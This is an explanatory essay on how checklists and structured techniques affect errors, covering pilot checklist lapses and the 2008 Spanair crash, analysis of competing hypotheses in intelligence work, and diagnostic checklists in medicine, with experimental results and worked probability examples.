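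Pilots sometimes answer a checklist item without verifying it, even when they are looking at the switch. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe a captain who answered "closed" when the first officer asked about the doors. The rear cargo door was open, and a light on the overhead panel showed it, but the captain was looking down at his flight bag. The first officer caught the mistake. On another flight, a captain answered "on" for a valve that supplies air from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that runs the aircraft's systems on the ground. He was looking straight at the switch, but the valve was off.

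An instruction to look would help the first captain but not the second, who seems to have seen what he expected to see. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights, and who may have set it a few minutes ago, has good reason to expect it to be right. A brief glance may not correct that expectation. Dismukes and Berman add that a pilot who answers from memory can confuse this flight with an earlier one. For example, he may remember setting the switch on a flight that morning.

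They explain many of the other failures in similar terms. With practice, running a checklist becomes fast and automatic, and reading it line by line feels slow and clumsy. Checking something twice within a few minutes feels like a waste of time. Interruptions break the usual sequence and remove the cue that normally prompts the next action. Because a careless check seldom has consequences, pilots get no sign that their habits are slipping. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, describes the result as reciting the checklist without carrying out the actions.

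The researchers call this account "somewhat speculative", and they could not ask the crews why they deviated. Pilots' reports offer some support for it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined a random sample of 1,299 reports to a US incident database and found 75 that described memory failures. Their categories included missing cues and "habit capture", in which a familiar routine takes over from what the pilot meant to do. But pilots choose what to report, and they can't report a lapse they never noticed, so the sample doesn't show how common such failures are.

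Time pressure is also part of the explanation, though the evidence is mixed. Crews on the 15 late flights did not deviate significantly more often than the others, but late flights aren't always rushed, and 15 are too few to rule out a difference. Habit also seems to matter, since crews that made more checklist deviations before take-off tended to make more afterwards. This suggests some pilots are consistently less careful.

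Dismukes and Berman recommend teaching pilots why these lapses happen, giving them feedback on their checking, and slowing the check down. They doubt that just telling pilots to follow procedures will help much. One first officer already slowed his checks by pointing at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out, which drew both pilots' eyes to the switch. Pointing could plausibly catch more errors, but the study didn't test this.

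### Madrid, 2008

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed seconds after take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, used the cockpit recordings to reconstruct the crew's checks in its report, *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft*, approved in July 2011.

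The crew had taxied out once that day with the flaps correctly set at 11 degrees, but turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. Mechanics disconnected the probe's heater, and the pilots, now well behind schedule, started their preparations again. The flight data recorder showed the flaps at zero from the time they taxied out again.

CIAIAC identifies four points at which the crew could have prevented the accident. The first was when the flaps should have been set. At Spanair, the first officer normally set them when the captain asked, but this time the captain didn't ask. The second was the checklist after engine start, where flaps and slats were the ninth and last item. The first officer had read eight items when the captain interrupted and told him to request permission to taxi, and they never returned to the ninth. The third was a briefing at the end of the taxi checklist,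 which should have covered the flaps. The crew left it out, possibly because they had already held it before the first attempt to depart.

The last was the final check before take-off. As the first officer read out the items, he said "eleven" twice for the flaps. The first "eleven" was the planned setting, which he could read from a panel between the seats. The second should have come from the display of the flaps' actual position. CIAIAC considers it highly unlikely that the display showed 11, because independent sensors on both wings would have had to fail in the same way. It concludes that he didn't actually check the instruments. The captain should have verified the answers, but he was turning the aircraft onto the runway and had to look outside.

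Nobody can know what the first officer saw or remembered. He had just read the right number from the panel, and the flaps had been at 11 degrees about 40 minutes earlier. He was also preoccupied with whether the automatic throttle would work, which he had brought up repeatedly. The commission attributes his mistake to expectation bias, or "looking without seeing", which may also explain the captain's wrong answer about the air valve. Anyone judging the final check by the voice recording alone would have marked the flaps as checked.

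The commission also criticises the checklists themselves for putting the flaps last. This went against design guidance from the early 1990s, because later items are more likely to be interrupted.

The one remaining safeguard was the MD-82's horn, which sounds if the crew begins the take-off run with the flaps in the wrong position. It didn't sound, and CIAIAC couldn't establish why. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had recommended that airlines test the horn before every flight. SAS, the airline that owned Spanair and had supplied its MD-82 checklists, received that advice but didn't add the test.

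## Analysis of competing hypotheses in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts seldom have a direct check like the display on which the Spanair crew could have read the flaps' true position. They choose between explanations using incomplete evidence, some of which an opponent may have planted, and they may not learn for years whether they chose correctly. Agencies have therefore tried to improve analysts' reasoning with structured analytic techniques.

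Structured analytic techniques were long optional. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. Part of the case for invading Iraq rested on an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his claims about biological weapons, as Karvetski and Mandel (2020) recount in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. A 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. Agencies now promote dozens of these techniques, including devil's advocacy and premortems.

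Critics, many of them decision scientists, object that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, not because anyone had shown that they worked. Trainers often reply that the techniques are unlikely to do harm, and that the alternative is unaided intuition. The best-tested technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Niemoczynski (2025) still calls Heuer's work widely influential in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article on the CIA's website.

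### Eight steps and a matrix

Heuer sets out the method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thinks most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then look for evidence to support it. They usually find some, but the same evidence often fits other answers just as well. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, for example, but poor evidence of which illness it is. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. His procedure has eight steps:

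1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of analysts with different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark it as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
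4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to distinguish them.
5. Work down each column and rank the hypotheses tentatively, trying to disprove them rather than prove them.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if a few critical items were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

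At step 5, Heuer treats the hypothesis with the fewest minuses as probably the most likely. He gives pluses much less weight because anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis. He calls this ranking rough, since some evidence matters more than other evidence, and insists that the analyst must make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix.

Software later made the rule more mechanical. In the scoring that Karvetski and Mandel reproduce from a widely used program, consistent evidence adds nothing to a hypothesis's score, while an item that is "very inconsistent" with the hypothesis lowers the score by 4 points if the item's credibility and relevance are both high, and by 1 point if both are low.

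### Where counting departs from probability

Suppose troops gather near a border. Hypothesis A is that they are on a routine exercise, and hypothesis B is that they are preparing to attack. Nine out of ten such gatherings in the past were exercises, so A starts at 90 percent and B at 10 percent. The analyst then learns that the army has cancelled leave and moved fuel forward. Each sign has a 40 percent chance of appearing in an exercise and an 80 percent chance before an attack, and the two are independent in either case.

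Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine this information. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064

Probability of A = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.064) ≈ 69 percent

An analyst using the matrix could reasonably mark both items as consistent with an attack and inconsistent with an exercise, since each would be absent from most exercises.

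| | A: exercise | B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave cancelled | − | + |
| Fuel moved forward | − | + |
| Number of minuses | 2 | 0 |
| Rank by counting | Second | First |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 69% | 31% |

Counting ranks the attack first because it leaves out how rare attacks are. Each item doubles the odds of an attack, but the odds started at 9 to 1 against, so the analyst would need four such items before an attack became the more likely explanation.

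Heuer partly addresses this by telling analysts to list their assumptions along with the evidence. The analyst could add a row for the rarity of attacks and give B a minus. But B would still win by one minus to two, and even a double minus would only produce a tie. Heuer also suggests that analysts may replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule uses these same probabilities, but the chapter doesn't explain how to combine them or where the starting probabilities come in.

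Counting is also inaccurate when items overlap. If the army always cancels leave when it moves fuel, the second report adds no information, and the correct probability of an exercise is 82 percent. The matrix still shows two minuses. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and that making the overlap more obvious made this worse.

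Analysts can also agree about all the evidence and still get different rankings. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A, taking 5 points from it, and three count more heavily against hypothesis B. An analyst who readily gives double minuses takes 6 points from B and ranks A first, while one who gives them reluctantly takes only 3 and ranks B first.

The rule works well when a piece of evidence rules out a hypothesis. If an exercise could never involve moving fuel, then seeing fuel moved would reduce the probability of an exercise to zero under Bayes' rule too. But intelligence evidence usually only makes a hypothesis somewhat less likely.

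These examples show that the rule can mislead, but not that it makes analysts worse in practice. Unaided analysts also neglect starting probabilities and count the same report twice. Users of ACH may override the rule's result, as Heuer tells them to. Only experiments can show which group does better.

### Early tests and the USS Iowa

In January 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published a study by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, that compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found significant advantages for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

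Cheikes and colleagues ran an experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and gave them 60 items of evidence about the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The participants weighed three explanations: a machine had rammed the powder in too hard, static electricity had ignited it, or the gun captain had planted a device. Half the participants, chosen at random, received a tutorial on analysis of competing hypotheses and filled in a matrix as they read.

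Nobody has established the cause of the explosion, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. The researchers tested whether participants who favoured an explanation after one round of evidence would rate the next round as more supportive of it. A correlation of zero between the two would mean no such bias.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 | 0.77 |
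| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant and the one in the second was not. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) also concluded in the journal version that ACH reduced bias only among people without experience in intelligence. Both groups largely agreed on which explanation an item of evidence supported, but the bias affected how much weight they gave it.

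The gap among inexperienced participants is large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The researchers also treated nine observations per person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The two groups rated the evidence at different times, since those without ACH did so only at the end. A check among the experienced participants found no sign that the delay mattered, but with 12 people it could easily have missed an effect. The experiment suggests that ACH may help beginners, but it is too small to show whether ACH helps professionals.

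### Fifty British analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) used a problem with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most new to the job, to take their scheduled ACH course either before or after the experiment. Those who took the course first had to use all eight ACH steps.

The analysts judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the region's population. They had 12 facts about the man, such as his age and language, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities by Bayes' rule are 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

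| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (correct: 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Karvetski and Mandel later summarised this result by saying that judgments were less coherent and marginally less accurate with ACH. The averages fit that summary, but the differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant. For accuracy, the confidence interval ran from about 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse. The data therefore make a worthwhile benefit on this problem unlikely, but they don't establish harm.

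The difference in the last row was significant and favoured ACH. Analysts using ACH, who had to compare every clue with every tribe, were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their probabilities were no better. Among analysts not using ACH, those who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but this link almost disappeared among those using it. The researchers suggest that the scoring rule explains this, because it discards much of what the analyst has just worked out. Their explanation fits the results, but they didn't predict this pattern and describe the explanation as speculative.

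Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Most of those with ACH broke its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, and they were less likely than the others to use the tribes' population shares. Of the analysts without ACH, 80 percent put the information into a similar matrix unprompted. Their instructions had also asked them to consider all the hypotheses, identify the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

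The experiment therefore compared a course and eight compulsory steps with a short prompt that covered much of the same material, rather than comparing structure with intuition. The longer procedure didn't produce better answers, but the experiment can't show how either group would have done against analysts with no prompt.

### More realistic evidence

Real analysts rarely have evidence as precise as a statement that exactly 75 percent of a tribe uses social media, so Karvetski and Mandel wrote six cases with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims by two informants whose reliability was graded on a scale that NATO uses.

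Before seeing the cases, the participants gave a number for each of these terms. The researchers could then calculate what each person should conclude from their own numbers. Participants with and without ACH did about equally well. Overall, they picked the hypothesis that was more likely by their own numbers in 65 percent of cases, and their estimates were much too close to 50-50.

Some of the cases were mirror images, with the same evidence but the two hypotheses swapped. Participants should have given mirrored answers to these, but their answers were inconsistent by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without. The 4-point gap just missed statistical significance, but it counts against the common belief that a fixed procedure makes judgments more consistent.

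This is the largest of these experiments, but it is a weak test of how well ACH works for trained professionals. The participants weren't analysts, and those using ACH got a one-page overview and instructions during the task instead of a course. Each case had only two hypotheses and three items of evidence, which most people can keep in mind without a matrix.

Dhami, Belton, De Werd and colleagues (2024) tested the matrix by itself. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The standard matrix did no better than plain paragraphs at getting people to look beyond the supporting evidence, but a matrix with the hypotheses in rows instead of columns did help. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read all the evidence on one hypothesis across a row. This is a single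 result from one problem, but agencies could easily test it on their own analysts.

The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. The researchers conclude that analysts may not have the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. That conclusion is too strong, because participants did not have to judge for themselves how strongly each item supported each hypothesis. In the USS *Iowa* experiment, the bias appeared in that judgment.

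Other experiments have failed to find a benefit. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested it with 191 law students investigating a suspect. Students with and without ACH both looked mainly for evidence that could clear him, so there was little bias to remove. Only about a third of those trained in ACH reported using the matrix.

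*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covers six experiments. It finds little or no overall benefit and possible harm, though some parts of the technique may help, and it advises agencies not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel also worked on several of the experiments, so the review is not an independent check on them. The advice would make sense even if ACH did no harm, because a compulsory procedure takes up training and working time, and these experiments give little sign that it improves analysts' judgments.

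Newer evidence is thin. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* reports that in an experiment by Otzipka (2025), people using ACH became more confident in their judgments of guilt without becoming more accurate or less biased. This account is second-hand, but if the finding holds up, it would count against Heuer's claim that users commonly become less confident.

### Recalibrating and averaging judgments

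Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also tried to improve their analysts' answers afterward. An analyst's probabilities for the four tribes can't all be right if they add up to more than 100 percent, so the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 to 15 percentage points and removed nearly all of the difference between analysts with and without ACH, whose errors had come largely from totals that were too high.

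Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points. Most of the gain came from averaging the first two or three analysts' answers.

These improvements are less impressive than they sound. An analyst who answered 25 percent for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, better than the typical analyst after the adjustment. One who copied the population shares would have had an error of 9.5 points, almost as good as the average of all 50. The researchers point out that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount.

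The ranking of the tribes is a better test. Adjusting the totals normally leaves an analyst's ranking unchanged, so it can't help much in finding the right hypothesis. Averaging the analysts' answers improved the ranking, but averaging random answers did not, so the analysts must each have known something useful that their individual mistakes had hidden. ACH did not improve the ranking by a comparable amount.

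ACH might make averaging people's judgments less useful. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had people judge the same hypotheses before and after using ACH, and the averaged judgments were more accurate before. The gap grew as more people's judgments were averaged. This may be because a shared scoring rule pushes everyone towards the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't cancel out.

Averaging has been tried on real forecasts too. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that a classified prediction market, where US analysts could see one another's combined forecasts, was more accurate than conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. Mandel (2019) replied that it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate. Averaging can't help with a hypothesis that nobody has listed. It also requires several people to put numbers on the same question, and most agencies prefer words such as "likely".

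### The defenders' case

One of Heuer's main arguments for ACH is that it leads analysts to consider more hypotheses. He cites India's 1998 nuclear tests, which US intelligence failed to predict because it saw no sign of preparations. He argues that analysts using ACH would have considered that India might be hiding its preparations, and would have asked whether they could expect to see any sign of them if it was. This is good advice, but Heuer is arguing with hindsight, and nobody can know which hypotheses those analysts would have listed.

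The main experiments don't test the whole method, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses. That leaves step 1, generating hypotheses, almost untested, though it is perhaps the most valuable part. Listing more hypotheses may also make analysts' probabilities less consistent. The British analysts' probabilities for the four separate tribes added up to far more than 100 percent, but when they judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100.

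Defenders also object that laboratory problems are unlike real analysis, where people work for weeks with hundreds of reports. Mandel and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help with tidy problems, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with messy ones. But one possible reason is that the matrix is partly an aid to memory, which matters more when there is more evidence. The US government's guide to these techniques recommends ACH particularly for large amounts of data, although it cites no evidence. The USS *Iowa* experiment came closest to testing this, but it was far too small. Critics can therefore conclude less about real cases from the laboratory results, but there is still no good evidence that ACH works on those cases.

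Heuer's other main argument is that the matrix leaves an audit trail, so colleagues can see how an analyst reached a conclusion and where they disagree. An approver could use it to find the few items on which a conclusion depends, and in step 6 Heuer suggests going back to the original sources for those items. If someone had done that with Curveball's claims, they might have discovered the fabrication. Filling in the matrix alone would not have exposed it, because his reports would have been listed as evidence like any other.

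None of these experiments gave reviewers finished matrices and counted the errors they found. In the written work of the 50 British analysts, those who used ACH reached final conclusions that matched their own earlier judgments less often than the other analysts did. The sample was small, but if this is common, an approver who studies the matrix may not be seeing the reasoning that produced the conclusion.

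## Checklists against diagnostic error in medicine

Doctors, like intelligence analysts, choose between explanations using incomplete evidence. But researchers can usually find out later what was wrong with the patient, so they can test whether a checklist leads doctors to the right diagnosis. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, clinicians reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022 and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15 percent. In 40 of those 52 cases, the doctors' failure to consider the correct diagnosis contributed to the error.

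Preventing diagnostic errors with a checklist is harder than using one in surgery, where the team mostly checks whether it has taken known steps. A diagnostic checklist has to bring up a possibility that the doctor has missed or dismissed.

### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors miss the right diagnosis. One theory is that the errors come from fast judgment. Doctors recognise many illnesses almost at once, without working through the alternatives, and this can go wrong in predictable ways known as cognitive biases. These include confirmation bias and search satisficing (stopping the search after finding one problem when the patient has two). If this theory is right, doctors who miss a diagnosis often know enough to reach it and need only a reason to think again.

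Debiasing checklists, a type of process checklist, are meant to provide that reason. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) tested one for heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. Its items include "Was my judgment affected by any cognitive bias?" and "What is the worst case scenario?"

The rival theory is that doctors make mistakes because they don't know enough or can't recall what they know. A doctor who has never learned how high potassium changes a heart tracing won't recognise the change by thinking longer. On this theory, the remedy would be more training or a content checklist. Sibbald and colleagues tested one with six headings: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals. Others list possible diagnoses for a symptom such as dizziness. These offer more help than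 headings do, because a doctor who reads "ischaemia" still has to know what poor blood supply to the heart looks like on the tracing.

The Swiss figures fit both theories, since a doctor can fail to consider a diagnosis through haste or through ignorance. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error in Rotterdam, argues that knowledge matters most. In *Diagnostic reasoning and diagnostic error*, she cites a study of 1,410 doctors in which the third with the highest exam scores on diagnosis had 2.9 fewer patient deaths per 1,000 visits than the third with the lowest. The difference is large, but doctors who score well may also be more careful or work in better clinics.

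The bias theory is hard to apply in practice, even if biases do cause many errors. Sibbald and colleagues point out that experts on bias have trouble agreeing on which bias is present in a case. A busy doctor using a checklist to find biases in his or her own thinking is unlikely to do better. A doctor who does detect a bias still needs to know the correct diagnosis.

### Asking doctors to think again

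*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a short debiasing checklist called SLOW. The letters stand for four prompts, "Sure about that?", "Look at the data", "Opposite" (what if the opposite is true?) and "Worst case scenario". Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half, chosen at random, had to complete the checklist after every case.

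Participants with the checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases and those without it solved 3.1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from about one case fewer with the checklist to half a case more, which makes a useful benefit unlikely. However, the investigators had wanted 168 participants and could use the answers of only 76 of the 300 they recruited, because most of the others quit early or gave careless answers.

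In separate interviews at an Edinburgh hospital, doctors liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. The trial showed no sign of better accuracy. Participants with the checklist didn't take significantly longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some just clicked through it.

The two researchers designed the cases to be solvable without advanced knowledge. But only one of 74 participants got the case about base rates right, which tests whether people take account of how common a condition is, so that case seems to have required more knowledge than intended. Most of the others had probably never learned how to do this, and they couldn't have learned it from a reminder to slow down.

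Sibbald and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist directly in their ECG experiment, with 40 doctors in their first year of specialist training and 21 cardiology trainees in at least their fourth year. Each participant was assigned at random to the debiasing checklist, the content checklist or a plain instruction to check the reading carefully. They all read the same 20 tracings, wrote an interpretation of each, and then reviewed it using their checklist or instruction.

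Ten of the tracings were meant to induce bias. Five came with a note suggesting a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In one note, a nurse was worried about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm the patient didn't have. The other five showed more than one important problem, so a reader who stopped after the first would miss at least one. The table gives the average number of errors per tracing, counting both missed and wrongly added diagnoses.

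| | Plain instruction | Debiasing checklist | Content checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctors, ordinary tracings | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| First-year doctors, misleading note | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| First-year doctors, several problems | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.36 |
| Senior trainees, ordinary tracings | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Senior trainees, misleading note | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Senior trainees, several problems | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

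Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, and the debiasing checklist did not help even on the tracings designed to induce bias. Averaged over all 20 tracings, first-year doctors made about 14 percent fewer errors with either checklist, while senior trainees made slightly more. The experiment was too small to show that this difference between the groups is real.

The results also make it doubtful that checking with the list caused the first-year doctors' improvement. Participants changed only 97 of their 1,220 interpretations after the second look, and these averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after. Any real advantage must therefore have come mostly from the first reading. The doctors had practised with their checklist and used it on earlier tracings, so they may already have had it in mind during that reading.

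Tracings with several problems produced the most errors, but this is weak evidence that search satisficing was the cause, because those tracings had more diagnoses to miss and each missed diagnosis counted as an error. The results for tracings with misleading notes are better evidence of bias, though those tracings may also have been harder to read.

Other debiasing checklists have a similar record. TWED, the process checklist with questions about threats and alternatives, raised scores from 12.5 to 18.5 out of 50 in a study with five cases. A similar study with ten cases found no improvement, according to *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, a systematic review by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues.

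Some ways of making doctors reconsider a diagnosis have failed, but guided reflection has shown a benefit. The doctor writes down each possible diagnosis with the findings for it, the findings against it and any expected findings that are missing. This resembles an ACH matrix, except that supporting evidence counts too. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed earlier research and found consistent improvements from guided reflection. Sibbald and colleagues describe the benefit as small but reasonably consistent, and add that the method takes a lot of effort and fails when doctors choose for themselves which cases to reconsider.

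### Supplying possible diagnoses

A content checklist that names diagnoses supplies some of the possibilities a doctor would otherwise have to think of. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, examined what happens when the list omits the correct diagnosis. They gave 90 medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group only had to name a final diagnosis, while another also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same instruction as the second, plus a list of 17 diagnoses that included the correct one for three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the list might not contain the answer.

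| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 59 |
| Told to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |

Telling students to consider alternative diagnoses made little difference, but giving them a list that included the correct one made a large difference. This supports the knowledge theory, although failing to think of the correct diagnosis wasn't the students' only problem. Those told to write down alternatives included the correct diagnosis 69 percent of the time but chose it only 53 percent of the time.

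The drop from 49 to 43 percent could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, simple arithmetic suggests that a list improves accuracy overall as long as it contains the right diagnosis for about one patient in five. The effect on confidence is more worrying, because students with a list were about 10 points more confident than those without one, whether or not the list contained the right diagnosis, after adjustment for case difficulty and whether the answer was correct.

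Investigators at the University of Iowa tested lists of diagnoses with real patients between 2010 and 2013. They randomised 14 physicians, who saw 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. After examining the patient, physicians in the checklist group read aloud a card for the main symptom, usually with the patient listening. The cards listed 22 possible diagnoses on average and marked those that doctors often miss or that are dangerous to miss. Reading a card took about 80 seconds.

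A month later, the investigators used medical records and phone calls to check whether the first diagnosis was right. The average error rate was 11.2 percent for physicians with the checklist and 17.8 percent for those without it (P = 0.46). Allowing for variation among physicians, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points lower with the checklist to 12 points higher. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the checklist works. The investigators calculated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 percent.

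During the visits, the checklist led a physician to correct a wrong diagnosis in just one of 53 patients. That patient's swollen legs were a side effect of medication rather than a sign of kidney failure. This correction accounts for about 2 points of the 6.6-point difference. The rest may be chance, or physicians may have thought harder because they knew they would have to read the card aloud. Physicians with the checklist considered almost twice as many diagnoses (6.5 compared with 3.4), yet the checklist led to only one correction, so the number of diagnoses considered is a poor measure of success.

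Emergency physicians had a significantly lower error rate with the checklist, 19.1 percent compared with 45.0 percent. But this compares three physicians with two, and the investigators looked at the subgroup only after seeing the data. Some of the recorded errors in the emergency department may also have been vaguely worded diagnoses, such as "abdominal pain" for a patient who had received the right treatment.

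### Who benefits

Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. The experiments tested checklists and other tools for improving diagnostic reasoning. After they removed three studies that trained participants with the tool beforehand, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by a pooled 0.20 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). For doctors whose accuracy averages 55 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would rise to 59 percent.

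Staal and colleagues call this effect small but clinically important and suggest that hospitals could use such tools routinely. The pooled result is good evidence that some of the tools help a little in experiments, but weaker evidence for routine use, because doctors at work may not use a tool on every case. A review for AHRQ, the US healthcare quality agency, adds that experiments have typically used inexperienced participants and difficult cases, which may exaggerate the benefit.

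Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist reduced diagnostic errors. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. The randomised results deserve more weight, since practice or a second look at the case could explain the before-and-after improvements.

The same review found that checklists of tasks, such as measuring the intervals on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven studies, while checklists aimed at the doctor's thinking did so in four of ten. The reviewers counted lists of diagnoses as aimed at thinking, so this isn't quite a comparison of content and process checklists. Sibbald led four of the five successful studies of task checklists, and in 2019 his team found no significant benefit from a checklist that had worked before. The advantage of task checklists therefore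 needs confirmation from other researchers.

The fifth success was a randomised experiment on chest X-rays. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, had 40 students examine 18 images, and half of the students used a content checklist. On images with several abnormalities, students found 50 percent of the abnormalities with the checklist and 42 percent without it. A content checklist may therefore be a better remedy for search satisficing than a warning about it, because the checklist lists other places to look.

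Content checklists are often said to help novices most and to help mainly with hard cases, which is plausible because people who make more errors have more to correct. Sibbald and colleagues note that one of their earlier experiments found a larger benefit for novices, and that another, where the checklist worked, used cases that produced almost three times as many errors as the cases in the 2019 experiment. AHRQ reports that in an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of diagnoses helped medical students with difficult cases, while checklists made them less accurate on easy ones. But Sibbald's team describes the differences in that experiment as very small and inconsistent, with one group of students improving only on the easy cases.

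In their pooled analysis, Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups and could not identify any factor that made a tool work better. The advantage for novices and hard cases is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it has not been established.

### Normal cases and false alarms

Most of these experiments included only patients who had something wrong with them, so they couldn't measure false alarms in healthy people. Suppose a doctor reads 100 heart tracings, 20 of them abnormal. A checklist raises the detection rate from 70 to 80 percent, but specificity, the share of normal tracings the doctor correctly calls normal, falls from 90 to 85 percent.

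| | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal tracings found, out of 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Normal tracings marked as abnormal, out of 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Tracings classified correctly, out of 100 | 86 | 84 |

Using the checklist on the 100 tracings finds two more abnormal ones and adds four false alarms. It is worth using if missing an abnormality is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. That is easy to believe if the abnormality is a heart attack and the false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a cardiologist. If only five of the 100 tracings were abnormal, the same change in rates would add almost ten false alarms for each extra abnormality found.

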